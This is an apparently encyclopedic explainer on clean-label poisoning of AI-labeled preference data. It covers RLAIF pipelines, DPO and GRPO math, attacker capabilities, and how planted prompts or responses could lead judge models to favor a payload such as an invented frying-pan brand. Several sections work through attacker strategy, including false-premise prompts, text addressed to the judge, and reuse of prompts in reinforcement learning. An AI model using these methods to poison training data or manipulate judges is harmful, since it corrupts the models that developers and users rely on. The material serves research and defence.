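# Clean-label poisoning of preference data through AI labelers

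## How does an AI model come to label preference data?

Clean-label poisoning of preference data is an attack on the training of a language model. Developers often finish training a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair labeled as better. In much of this data, another AI model chooses the label. An attacker may be able to add a prompt or an answer to this data without access to the labels. If the labeling model picks the planted answer, training pushes the new model toward it, and anyone inspecting the dataset will find no forged labels.

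Each entry in a preference dataset is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one stored as chosen and the other as rejected. Comparisons caught on because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an excellent one. People supply the labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), while a language model supplies them in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The model that labels the data is called the judge, or AI labeler, and the model being trained is called the policy. Using an AI labeler is attractive in large part because it costs less. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) put the cost of labels for a prompt with nine responses at about ¥150 for three people to compare all 36 possible pairs, and ¥0.32 for GPT-3.5.

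### One pair, from prompt to record

One question in RewardBench, a public test set, asks why the second batch of pancakes browns so much faster. One response says briefly that the pan is already hot. The other is longer and also mentions leftover batter, oil and the type of pan. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave this pair to 21 AI judges. All 21 found more explanatory depth in the longer answer, and 18 found the shorter one more concise. RewardBench labels the longer answer as the better one.

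To make a training pair, a developer sends a question to two or more models and collects their answers. A program then pastes the question, the answers and written instructions into one input for the judge, the AI model that compares the answers. The instructions define what counts as better and may include worked examples or a scoring scale. The judge returns a verdict, and the program saves the question with the winner under "chosen" and the loser under "rejected".

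Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write this as R = P(X, C), where X is the set of texts to evaluate, C is the context (instructions, criteria, examples) and R is the result. The judge scores a single text, compares two, and can rank three or more. The developer can turn scores and rankings into pairs by taking a high-placed answer as chosen and a low-placed one as rejected. The stored pair doesn't include the reason for the choice, so it looks the same whether the longer pancake answer won on depth, length or layout.

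### What the label does in training

One way to use the pairs is to train a reward model, which gives each response a score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. For a single pair it is:

−log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

Here x is the prompt, r(x, chosen) and r(x, rejected) are the reward model's scores for the two responses, log is the natural logarithm, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and 0 to one half. The formula rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. The loss shrinks as the chosen response's score rises above the rejected one's. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to write responses that score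 highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. Its loss for one pair is:

−log σ( β log( π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x) ) − β log( π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x) ) )

The term π(chosen | x) is the probability the policy assigns to the chosen response after prompt x, and π_ref(chosen | x) is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The rejected response has the same two terms. The number β sets how strongly training ties the policy to the reference. Each logarithm measures how much the policy's probability for a response has risen or fallen since training began, and these changes replace the reward model's scores.

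The judge's label determines which changes to the policy lower the loss, as a toy case shows. Suppose the policy has only two possible answers to the pancake question and gives the short one 70% of the time and the long one 30%. Let β be 0.1. Before any training, the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log(0.5), about 0.69. If the judge marked the long answer as chosen and the policy shifts to giving it 90% of the time, the loss falls to about 0.55. If the judge had marked the short answer instead, the same shift would have raised the loss to about 0.86.

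The push continues past 90%. At 99% the loss is about 0.46, and it keeps falling as the rejected answer becomes rarer. A single pair on its own would keep pushing indefinitely, but other pairs push in other directions, and developers limit how long they train. Rafailov and colleagues also show that DPO gives a pair more weight when the policy's own implied scores rank the two responses the wrong way round, so a label that contradicts what the policy has learned so far produces a larger correction than one that confirms it.

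### Three pipelines

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced RLAIF to train an assistant at the AI company Anthropic to be harmless without human labels for harm. Crowdworkers trying to bait a model into harmful talk wrote 42,496 of the prompts, and a language model wrote another 140,335. Anthropic's assistant, after a first round of fine-tuning, wrote two responses to each prompt. The judge model's input contained the conversation, the two responses as options (A) and (B), and one of 16 written principles drawn at random, such as an instruction to pick what a wise and friendly person would be more likely to say.

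The team used the probabilities that the judge gave to "(A)" and "(B)" as soft labels, so a 70–30 split entered training as 70–30. This worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. When the judge reasoned step by step first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and the team got the best results by clamping them to between 40% and 60%. The AI labels covered only harmlessness. For helpfulness, the team still used 135,296 human comparisons, and it trained one preference model (another name for a reward model) on both sets of labels.

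In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) extended AI labels to general helpfulness and published the resulting dataset. They gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. Four models answered each prompt, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that included commercial systems such as GPT-4 and Bard and open models from many groups. GPT-4 read all four answers in one input and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written rationale. To train a reward model on this data alone, the team averaged each answer's four scores and, in each pair of answers, treated the one with the higher average as preferred.

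Later projects continued to use that design. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, used answers from 22 models with GPT-4o as the only judge, and the top-rated answer became the chosen one, according to *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a later recipe from the same institute, in which the preference data for the version of Olmo 3 that answers without visible reasoning draws on 259,922 prompts. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) divides this set into 125,000 pairs labeled by a GPT judge, 125,000 made without a judge and 10,000 from longer conversations.

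In the pairs without a judge, the answer from a large model (Qwen3 32B) is labelled chosen and the answer from a tiny one (Qwen3 0.6B) rejected, regardless of what they say. For the judged half, the Olmo team first replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and used newer models to write the answers. The resulting policy was no better than one trained on the previous generation's data, and sometimes worse. The team suspects that the answers had all become too good, which left little contrast between chosen and rejected. It fixed this by always including answers from weak models and using the worst answer as the rejected one.

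The judge also tended to favor longer answers, so for chat and multi-turn prompts the team dropped pairs whose responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens (word fragments). The last training stage also uses AI judgments. Qwen3 32B scores the policy's new answers to chat prompts between 0 and 1, and those scores serve directly as rewards.

The policy can learn preferences from this data that extend well beyond its prompts. *How Language Models Learn Taste* followed the smaller Olmo 3 model through its training and asked it to choose a sauce. The model chose pesto 27% of the time before DPO and 67% after. Its preferences between brands also shifted, although the study searched the DPO pairs for product recommendations in 26 categories and found almost no brands. The study could not rule out indirect associations elsewhere in the data.

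### How often judges and people agree

Current judges are very good when an answer is right or wrong and much less predictable on questions of taste. Cao and colleagues compared 21 judges with the existing labels of 17 datasets, leaving out ties, so random guessing would score 50%. Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model, did best on average. It matched 93.5% of the labels in JudgeBench, which includes comparisons decided by correctness, 76.0% in HelpSteer2, a set of human ratings, and only 64.0% of the votes from Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots.

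The remaining 36% cannot simply be counted as errors, because people also disagree with one another. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between model responses, the human annotators reached only 0.28. Replacing one of three human labels with one from Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.33, while using either of two GPT-5.6 models lowered it to 0.24. Across 20 datasets of many kinds, the AI judges passed the paper's test for replacing a human annotator in 71 of 201 cases, and in 95 when each judge used its best prompting method.

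AI judges also resemble each other. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had people and two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, compare AI-generated research ideas, with ties allowed. The two models gave exactly the same verdict 82.0% of the time, while two people did so 44.0% of the time. The models matched a person 63.7% and 65.0% of the time. Most mismatches between models and people involved a tie on one side, and opposite verdicts were rare. The sample was small (150 comparisons), but it suggests that a second AI judge is a less independent check than a second person. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found a similar level of agreement between a model and experts, with GPT-5-Thinking siding with the majority of three experts on 75.3% of overall preferences.

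Older studies found lower agreement, and the judges they tested labelled datasets that are still in circulation. Cui and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched individual annotators 59.7% of the time with ties included, where chance would give 33%, and that the annotators matched each other about as often. Li and colleagues found 58.6% agreement for GPT-3.5 with ties left out. The rate was 78% on open questions but less than half on multiple-choice problems. At any of these rates, labels that some reader would dispute are common, so one odd label gives a developer little reason to suspect an attack.

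### Where outsiders' text gets in

Data poisoning means planting or altering training examples to change what the trained model does. The payload is the content or behavior the attacker wants the model to acquire. Some poisoning is meant to affect everything the model writes, for instance by making it write favorably about a certain company. With a backdoor, the model shows the planted behavior only when its input contains a particular word or pattern, called the trigger, and otherwise behaves normally. Tests that don't include the trigger will miss the backdoor.

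An attacker can most easily reach preference data through its prompts. About 20,000 of the prompts sampled for UltraFeedback came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had posted. In the Olmo 3 preference data, 30,248 prompts, nearly 12%, come from WildChat, a log of conversations between the public and a chatbot. WildChat also supplies prompts for the final stage, in which a judge scores the policy's answers directly. Olmo 3 also reuses 22,303 prompts from UltraFeedback, so text that someone planted in a prompt in 2023 could have reached a model trained two years later, though paired with newly written answers.

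Responses are harder for an attacker to influence than prompts. Models wrote them in all three pipelines, and in Constitutional AI both responses in each pair came from the developer's own model. Outsiders can influence responses when someone else's model writes them, as with most of UltraFeedback's pool of 17 models, or when a developer downloads finished responses along with the prompts. How much of this a realistic attacker could control is a separate question.

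In one half of Olmo 3's preference data, the label depends only on which model wrote the response, so a planted response cannot change it. In the other half, an AI judge receives the prompt and every candidate response in the same input as the developer's instructions, and its output depends on all of that text, including any planted response.

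## What does the attacker control, and in what sense is the label clean?

Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, write a judge's verdict as a function of the texts in its input, which in slightly simplified form is:

label = J(x, y1, y2 | R)

J is the judge, x is the prompt, y1 and y2 are the two responses, and R is the judge's instructions, or rubric. The label records which response won. A clean-label attacker chooses the prompt, one or both responses, or all three texts, but cannot modify J, R or the stored label.

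Suppose an attacker wants a new model to recommend Pellworth, an invented brand of frying pan. This recommendation is the payload. The attacker plants an answer to the pancake question that explains the hot pan properly and adds that a Pellworth pan heats more evenly. Another model writes the rival answer, and the judge compares the two. The resulting pair pushes the policy toward Pellworth if the planted answer wins and away from it if the planted answer loses.

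The judge receives all four texts in one input, even though the formula separates R from the others. A planted response can therefore contain sentences that read like instructions to the judge. This falls within the attack model because it leaves R unchanged.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's knowledge and, separately, by their capabilities. One capability is query access, the ability to send a model inputs and see its outputs. Anyone can buy query access to a commercial judge such as GPT-4.1 and test planted answers beforehand, but the attacker has to guess R unless the developer has published it. NIST also notes that a backdoor requires control over inputs at the time of use, because someone has to supply the trigger. If the trigger is a common name, ordinary users will supply it unknowingly.

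### Who else could tamper with a pair

Label flipping reverses this division of control. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) studies an annotator who can change the label on a pair but not its prompt or responses. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) lets a malicious annotator also write the prompt, while a model writes both responses. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives the attacker the most control, allowing them to add complete, labeled pairs to a dataset that developers use.

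Chatbot users can also set labels if the developer trains on their votes. In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), the attacker chooses the prompt and the vote, but the chatbot always writes the response. The attacker asks the chatbot to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, and upvotes the false one when it appears. In *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024), the attacker only writes prompts. A model answers them, and a reward model scores the answers.

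In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) describe an attacker in image generation who closely matches the author of planted responses. This contributor submits a prompt and two images for annotation but has no say over the label. They assume the contributor can get into the annotation workflow. They also note that if an AI judge replaces the annotators, the attack works only if the judge prefers the planted image, which they did not test.

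| Adversary | Prompt | Responses | Label | Judge's instructions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator who only labels | No | No | Yes | No | *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* |
| Annotator who also writes prompts | Yes | No | Yes | No | Rando and Tramèr |
| Supplier of finished pairs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Baumgärtner and colleagues |
| Chat user who votes | Yes | Only through the prompt | Yes | No | Hillel and colleagues |
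| Rubric editor | No | No | Only through the instructions | Yes | Ding and colleagues |
| Prompt author | Yes | Only through the prompt | No | No | Chen and colleagues |
| Response author | Sometimes | One or both | No | No | Duan and colleagues (images) |

The prompt author and the response author are the two clean-label attackers. The rubric editor is a borderline case. The judge still assigns every label in the ordinary way, but the editor has changed the criteria it applies, and an attacker who can do this has less need to plant anything. The attack model therefore doesn't allow the attacker to change R or the label.

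### Three meanings of "clean"

The term "clean-label" comes from image classification. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) uses it for attacks that need no control over labeling, and adds that the poisoned images look correctly labeled to an expert. With images, these two properties usually go together. If one person labels a slightly altered photo of a frog as a frog, the next person will probably agree.

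In AI-labeled preference data, a judge model assigns the labels and a person may check them, and the two can disagree. A developer might therefore want to know at least three things about a stored label: whether the normal process assigned it, whether the judge would assign it again, and whether a careful person would agree with it.

NIST defines clean-label poisoning by the labeling process alone: the attacker does not control the labels of the poisoned examples. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) also treats the lack of control over labeling as the critical difference from other poisoning, but it describes the poisoned images as "correctly" labeled too, in quotation marks. For a preference pair, the process was normal if the file contains the verdict that the judge returned. A developer can check this against the judge's logs, but not by reading the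 two answers.

Rerunning the judge is a different test from checking the logs, and it can give a different result. A judge that samples its output at random may return either verdict on a close pair, so the planted response could win one run without any tampering with the label and lose the next.

Rerunning the labeler can also reproduce a forged label. The attacker in Baumgärtner and colleagues' study wrote the labels, but the team also trained a reward model on unpoisoned Reddit votes. That model scored the planted answers above answers the dataset had marked as rejected about 80% of the time. If it had done the labeling, the attacker would have needed to forge the labels for only about one in five of these pairs.

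The strictest test of a clean label is whether a human would agree with it, and researchers apply this test more or less strictly. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) require every poisoned example to appear correctly labeled to a human, so that the attack would survive inspection. A person checking the data would notice a picture of a plane labeled "bird".

Jian and Yang (2026), in *DPOison-VL*, apply the same idea to preference pairs for models that read images as well as text. Given the altered image, a human inspector must find the chosen response "genuinely better" than the rejected one. The inspector has to compare two answers, which is more demanding than naming the object in a photo. Jian and Yang's attacker also contributes pairs that are already labeled. Those labels are correct, but they would fail NIST's definition if the attacker supplied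 them.

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) uses a much weaker standard for a clean label. Instruction tuning trains a model on prompts with example answers, so there is no verdict to check, and the paper treats the answer itself as the label. Because open-ended questions have no single correct answer, a poisoned answer counts as clean if it is meaningful and grammatical, even though the attacker controls every word. In one attack, another model writes answers that mention McDonald's. Such answers can meet the standard without being better than any alternative. A developer therefore can't use it to check a preference label, which is right only if the chosen answer is better than the rejected one.

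All of these definitions allow the attacker to tamper with the example itself. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) separates clean labels from clean samples for this reason. An image of a handwritten digit can keep its correct label after an attacker has altered the pixels. Among the attacks the survey compares, only one, which reorders the training data, leaves the samples completely unmodified. Similarly, the label on the Pellworth answer may be honest even though the attacker wrote the answer to plant a brand name.

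### Merited and mistaken labels

When the normal process picks the planted response, we call the label merited if a careful human would also have picked it, and mistaken if not. The careful human reads both responses against the instructions given to the judge, checks the factual claims, and doesn't know who wrote either response.

Suppose the planted Pellworth answer competes with a single vague sentence about heat. The judge picks the planted answer, and a careful reader probably would too, despite the advertising, so the label is merited. Now suppose the planted answer spends three tidy paragraphs wrongly claiming that batter grows sweeter as it stands, while the rival correctly says that the pan is hotter. If the judge picks the planted answer, the label is mistaken, but as in the first case, nobody has forged anything.

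Some authors would not call the mistaken label clean. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) records an attack as clean-label only if the poisoned data must pass a manual check that the label is correct. The definitions used by Tsipras and colleagues and by Jian and Yang would also exclude the mistaken label. Under NIST's definition, both labels are clean because the attacker controlled neither.

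Both usages are reasonable. NIST's definition describes the access an attacker needs, while the stricter definitions describe what an inspector would notice. The attack on AI labelers assumes an attacker without access to the labels, so it includes cases where the labels are mistaken. Because the definitions differ, a result about "clean-label" attacks in one paper may not cover attacks that another paper calls clean-label.

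A more accurate judge would produce fewer mistaken labels, but it would still prefer planted answers that are better. A person who relabels a sample of the data could expose the mistaken labels but would confirm the correct ones.

The distinction between them is unclear on questions of taste. Human annotators of the MultiPref dataset agreed with one another only weakly, so for many pairs the judgment depends on which careful person reads them. A majority vote among several readers would produce a label, but a narrow majority is weak evidence of merit. Merit is also judged one pair at a time, so a reader who sees one answer that praises Pellworth may take it for a cook's opinion and have no way of knowing that 499 other answers praise it too.

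### How many planted pairs help the attacker

The judge will reject some of the planted responses, and those pairs work against the attacker. Let n be the number of planted pairs in which exactly one response carries the payload, and let q be the win probability. On average, nq pairs teach the payload and n(1 − q) pairs teach against it. The difference is the attacker's net yield:

nq − n(1 − q) = n(2q − 1)

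For 500 planted pairs, this gives:

| Win probability q | Pairs that teach the payload | Pairs that teach against it | Net yield | Net yield if the developer discards losing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 400 | 100 | 300 for the attacker | 400 for the attacker |
| 0.5 | 250 | 250 | None | 250 for the attacker |
| 0.3 | 150 | 350 | 200 against the attacker | 150 for the attacker |

At a win probability of 0.3, the attack backfires because the policy would learn to avoid Pellworth. Adding more pairs of the same quality would strengthen that avoidance.

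The experiments of Baumgärtner and colleagues give some idea of realistic values for q. Their planted answers praised or criticized one of six targets, including Coca Cola and Pfizer. A reward model trained on unpoisoned data from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset scored the planted answers above the dataset's rejected answers 58% of the time, but above its preferred answers only 22% of the time. With 500 pairs, the attacker would win 77 more than it lost in the first comparison and lose 278 more than it won in the second. On the Reddit data the rates were 80% and 65%, so the attacker would win most pairs in both comparisons.

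These rates come from reward models, and a prompted AI judge might behave differently. Still, the rates depend heavily on the rival answer. An attacker who writes both responses can supply a weak rival. Otherwise, the rival is whatever another model produces.

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive a related factor for the defender. When a share ε of the training labels has been flipped at random, the error bound they prove for a modified version of DPO grows with 1/(1 − 2ε). For the attacker, a lost pair is one whose label came out the wrong way, so ε corresponds to 1 − q and 1 − 2ε becomes 2q − 1. In both cases the signal disappears as the labels approach a coin toss, although their result bounds the error of the trained policy and the yield only counts pairs.

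### When pairs don't count equally

The calculation assumes that every pair has the same weight in training, which is true for DPO at the start. Jian and Yang give the weight of a pair as β σ(−βm), where m, the margin, is the difference between the two logarithms in the DPO loss. Before training, m is zero for every pair, so every weight is β/2. Even then, two pairs can move the policy in different directions, because the update also depends on the text of the responses.

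As the policy learns the payload, the losing pairs gain weight. With 500 pairs at q = 0.8, and leaving out the common factor β, the 400 winning pairs start with a total weight of 200 and the 100 losing pairs, which train the policy in the opposite direction, start with 50. Suppose training then shifts the policy toward every planted response by the same amount, so that βm is 1 for the winning pairs and −1 for the losing ones. Each winning pair now has a weight of about 0.27 and each losing pair about 0.73, so the totals become about 108 and 73.

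If the planted pairs were the only data, the winning and losing pairs would balance once σ(βm) for the winning pairs reached 0.8, the judge's win rate. The losing pairs therefore limit how strongly the model can learn the payload, as well as slowing the learning. If the attacker could forge all 500 labels, the planted pairs would impose no such limit.

Soft labels of the kind used in Constitutional AI give the same net yield at the start of training. If the judge's probabilities favor the planted response 80–20, each pair pushes toward the payload 60% as strongly as a hard-labeled pair would, so 500 such pairs have the same effect as 300 hard-labeled ones.

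Discarding the losing pairs changes the result much more. The yield becomes nq, which is positive if the judge ever picks a planted response. Fine-tuning a model only on the chosen responses has this effect, because the rejected responses don't influence the fine-tuning. Baumgärtner and colleagues did this before their reinforcement learning stage.

Pipelines that collect several answers per prompt can discard losing responses too. Suppose a judge rates four answers, and the developer uses the best as chosen and the worst as rejected and discards the other two. If a planted answer ranks first 30% of the time and last 10% of the time, 500 planted answers will produce 150 pairs for the payload and 50 against it, and the other 300 answers will be discarded. The attacker comes out 100 pairs ahead, whereas the same 30% win rate with only two answers per prompt would leave the attacker 200 pairs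 behind. Olmo 3's recipe includes answers from weak models, which also makes a competent planted answer less likely to rank last.

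## What can an attacker do who controls only the prompts?

In many pipelines the developer chooses the models that write the responses, so an outside attacker can influence a pair only through its prompt. This is the weakest form of the attack. The prompt has to make the payload appear in one response but not the other, and the judge then has to prefer the response that contains it.

If both responses recommend Pellworth pans, or neither does, the label teaches the policy little about Pellworth. Suppose each response carries the payload with probability p, independently of the other. The chance that exactly one of them does is:

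2p(1 − p)

If each response to a prompt carries the payload with probability p, the chance that exactly one response in a pair carries it is largest when p is 0.5, and even then half of the attacker's prompts are wasted. The chance is 18% when p is either 0.1 or 0.9, so a prompt that nearly always produces the payload is no more useful than one that rarely does. A pool of dissimilar models helps the attacker. If one model produces the payload 90% of the time and the other 20%, then 74% of pairs will carry it in only one response.

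### An experiment with random choices

Hillel and colleagues came closest to testing this attack in their *LLM Hypnosis* experiments. They reasoned that a poisoning prompt should resemble the question the attacker cares about, and should produce the payload sometimes but not always. An upvote would have little effect if the model already gave the false answer every time.

Their prompts asked for a random choice between a true and a false statement. In one example, about an animal the team made up called the "wag", the false statement was that it lives in the African jungle, and the true one was that no such species is known. GPT-5 gave the false statement in 43% of its replies, over five trials of 30 samples. Two much smaller models gave it more often, Qwen 2.5 7B in about 47% of replies and Zephyr 7B in about 68%, each over three trials of 300 samples. Zephyr sometimes added other text around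 the statement, and the team counted those replies too. By the formula above, at any of these rates the payload would appear in exactly one of the two responses in 44% to 50% of pairs.

For the training test, the team simulated the logs of a malicious user. A script combined the prompts with prepared true and false statements, then marked the false ones as good and the true ones as bad. The main training set combined 200 of these poisoned examples with 1,800 examples from UltraFeedback. The team trained Zephyr mostly with KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad instead of from pairs.

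| Payload and method | Chose the payload from two options | Gave the payload in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| False answers planted directly after plain questions, KTO | 97% | 93% |
| Invented animal, random-choice prompt, KTO | 51% | No lasting effect at this size |
| Invented animal, random-choice prompt plus the target question, KTO | 65% | No lasting effect at this size |
| Insecure code, KTO | 53% | 60% |
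| Invented animal, DPO | 11% | 5% |

Before training, the model chose the false statement about the wag 5% of the time. The simplest version of the attack raised this to 51%, which is about what guessing between the two options would produce. Adding the target question to the end of the poisoned prompt raised it to 65%.

Open questions were much harder to affect. When asked what a wag is, the model went back to what it had known before, even when the team raised the poisoned share to 40% of 5,000 examples. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples in a set of 10,000, the payload appeared in 16% of answers. In the first row of the table, where the false answer followed the plain question in the training data, the model repeated it almost every time. This suggests that much of what the model learns from the random-choice prompt stays tied to that prompt, and ordinary users don't ask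 a chatbot to choose at random.

The insecure code turned off the check that a website's security certificate is genuine. For this code, the open-ended rate was as high as the multiple-choice rate, and the team suggests that strengthening something the model can already do is easier than overriding its knowledge. If so, an attacker would have more success promoting a real brand of pan than an invented one like Pellworth.

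When the poisoned examples contained false financial news, the model chose the false headline in the two-option test about 81% of the time, up from 34%, but its open-ended answers changed only at high doses. Even 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones raised the two-option rate to 73%, so the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

The team describes the DPO results as comparable to those with KTO, but at 11% and 5%, they are far weaker. The difference matters for AI-labeled data because pipelines such as Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 train on their preference pairs with DPO. The team tested DPO only on the invented animal, so it isn't clear whether the insecure code result would hold with DPO.

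### When a judge casts the vote

In all of these runs, the simulated attacker also cast the vote, so the false statement won every time. If a judge voted instead, the false statement could win with any probability from 0 to 1.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) prints a typical set of judge instructions. The judge must choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions and answers the question, and accuracy is one of the factors it should consider. Under a random-choice prompt, the true and the false statement follow the user's instructions equally well, so the judge has no reason to favor the false one on that ground, and accuracy counts against it. Such prompts may therefore be close to the worst choice for an attacker who depends on a judge, even though they worked for a malicious voter.

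An attacker who asks for the payload directly needs a prompt that some models follow and others resist. When one response complies and the other refuses or argues, the judge has a reason to choose the first because it followed the instruction. If every model complies, both responses contain the payload, and the label can't favor it over an alternative.

An attacker who controls only the prompts might use ordinary writing tasks with a false assumption built in. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin et al., 2026) tested eight models on 300 false claims. When a claim stood alone, the models corrected it between 80% and 99% of the time. The same claims were then placed inside routine tasks that discouraged unrequested comments. Of the claims each model had corrected before, Qwen3.5-Plus now failed to correct 19% and GPT-5.1 failed to correct 90%. The researchers tried up to ten versions of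 the task per claim, and models complied after a median of one to four tries, so a single prompt would work less often than these figures suggest.

*Pander Score* (2026) found the same tendency in all 18 models it tested, again to widely varying degrees. On its scale of deference to assumptions in an instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 84. A developer who draws responses from a varied pool of models would probably get both compliant and resistant answers to such a prompt. The attacker would not need to include a coin toss, which would make the prompt look strange.

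Suppose the prompt asks for a shop notice and assumes that Pellworth pans heat evenly. One model writes the notice, and another replies that it knows of no such brand. A judge that weighs instruction-following heavily may choose the notice. A careful person reading the same instructions might agree, which would make the label merited. A third model might write the notice and add that someone should check the claim. *Pander Score* recommends this kind of answer where accuracy matters to the user. It would compete strongly with the plain notice but still repeat part of the payload.

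### Do judges reward a false premise?

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* used Claude Sonnet 5 to find pairs in Olmo 3's preference data in which exactly one response endorsed something the user had assumed.

| The user's assumption | Pairs with one endorsing response | Endorsing response chosen |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1,481 | 87.3% |
| Impossible to verify | 822 | 49.6% |
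| False | 3,761 | 10.6% |

At 10.6%, an attacker with 500 such pairs would win 53 and lose 447. But half of the dataset was labeled without a judge, and in that half, a large model that corrects more errors than a tiny one would produce the same pattern.

The middle row may be the most relevant to an advertiser. A judge can't easily check a claim like "Pellworth pans heat more evenly", and endorsing such claims brought neither an advantage nor a penalty. A small advantage from something else, such as a clearer or fuller answer, could therefore decide which answer the judge prefers.

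An older experiment shows how much the result depends on the competing response. Sharma, Tong and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They scored the replies with the preference model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on a mix of human and AI judgments. The model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. The agreeing reply usually scored below a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored higher 45% of the time.

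The agreeing replies had an unusual advantage because the team used another preference model to pick each one from 4,096 attempts. A prompt-only attacker can't select responses this way. The preference model is also several years old and scores responses without written instructions, unlike a prompted judge. Still, the result suggests that a reply that agrees with a false premise is most likely to be preferred when the other reply corrects the premise curtly.

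### Writing to the judge inside the prompt

The judge reads the prompt, so an attacker could also use it to address the judge directly, for instance by including a sentence about what makes an answer good. No published experiment appears to have measured how often this works. Studies of attacks on judges usually put the hostile text in a response. The attacker in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) can alter only their own response, and *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (2025) adds the hostile text to one of the answers without changing the question.

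There is some evidence that words outside the responses can change a verdict. In *Bias in the Loop* (2026), a Qwen3 judge compared two programs and chose the wrong one, but reversed its verdict when the researchers replaced its neutral instructions with a version that favored the other program. However, an attacker who controls only the prompts cannot edit the judge's instructions. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also leaves the responses unchanged in some of its tests and adds misleading context, such as a bandwagon cue (a suggestion that other people favor one of the answers).

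An experiment by Sharma and colleagues comes closer to testing the prompt field. In one version, they began the conversation with an extra exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. The preference model then favored sycophantic replies less. A few words in the conversation can therefore change the scores, at least when they ask for honesty. It is unknown whether words asking for something worse would change a current judge's scores as much.

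The prompt is also poorly suited to this kind of message. The attacker writes it before the responses exist, so they can't know which response to tell the judge to choose. They have to describe the payload, for example by stating that good answers name a brand. The models that write the responses read the same sentence and may follow it. If it raises each model's chance of including the payload from 50% to 90%, the share of useful pairs, in which only one response contains the payload, falls from 50% to 18%. The judge's preference for the payload would have to become much stronger to make up for the loss.

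It may also be hard for a judge to tell such a sentence from an ordinary request, since users often say what kind of answer they want and a judge should take that into account. A sentence that tells the judge how to vote, by contrast, is out of place in a response.

### Using the same prompts again

A pipeline that includes a later reinforcement learning stage may reuse the prompts there, with new answers from the policy. Rando and Tramèr say that their backdoor attack depends on this reuse. Without it, the reward model could learn to favor the payload on poisoned prompts that are never used to train the policy.

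Reinforcement learning can also make better use of a payload that appears rarely. In GRPO, a common method, the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training strengthens or weakens each answer according to its advantage:

advantage = (the answer's score − the group's average score) / the group's standard deviation

If the policy includes the payload 10% of the time and writes eight answers, there is a 57% chance that some answers contain it and others don't, compared with 18% for a pair. If a single answer carries the payload and scores 1 while the other seven score 0, its advantage is about 2.6 and each of the others gets about −0.4. Training therefore strongly reinforces the rare answer, and the policy gives it more often. This reinforcement stops once every answer carries the payload, because the scores no longer differ.

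All of this works only if the scorer rates the payload above the true statement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a related result, that optimizing against a reward increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the starting model's high-scoring answers. A planted prompt could help create that situation for a payload, but if the scorer rates the true statement higher, optimization will train the payload away.

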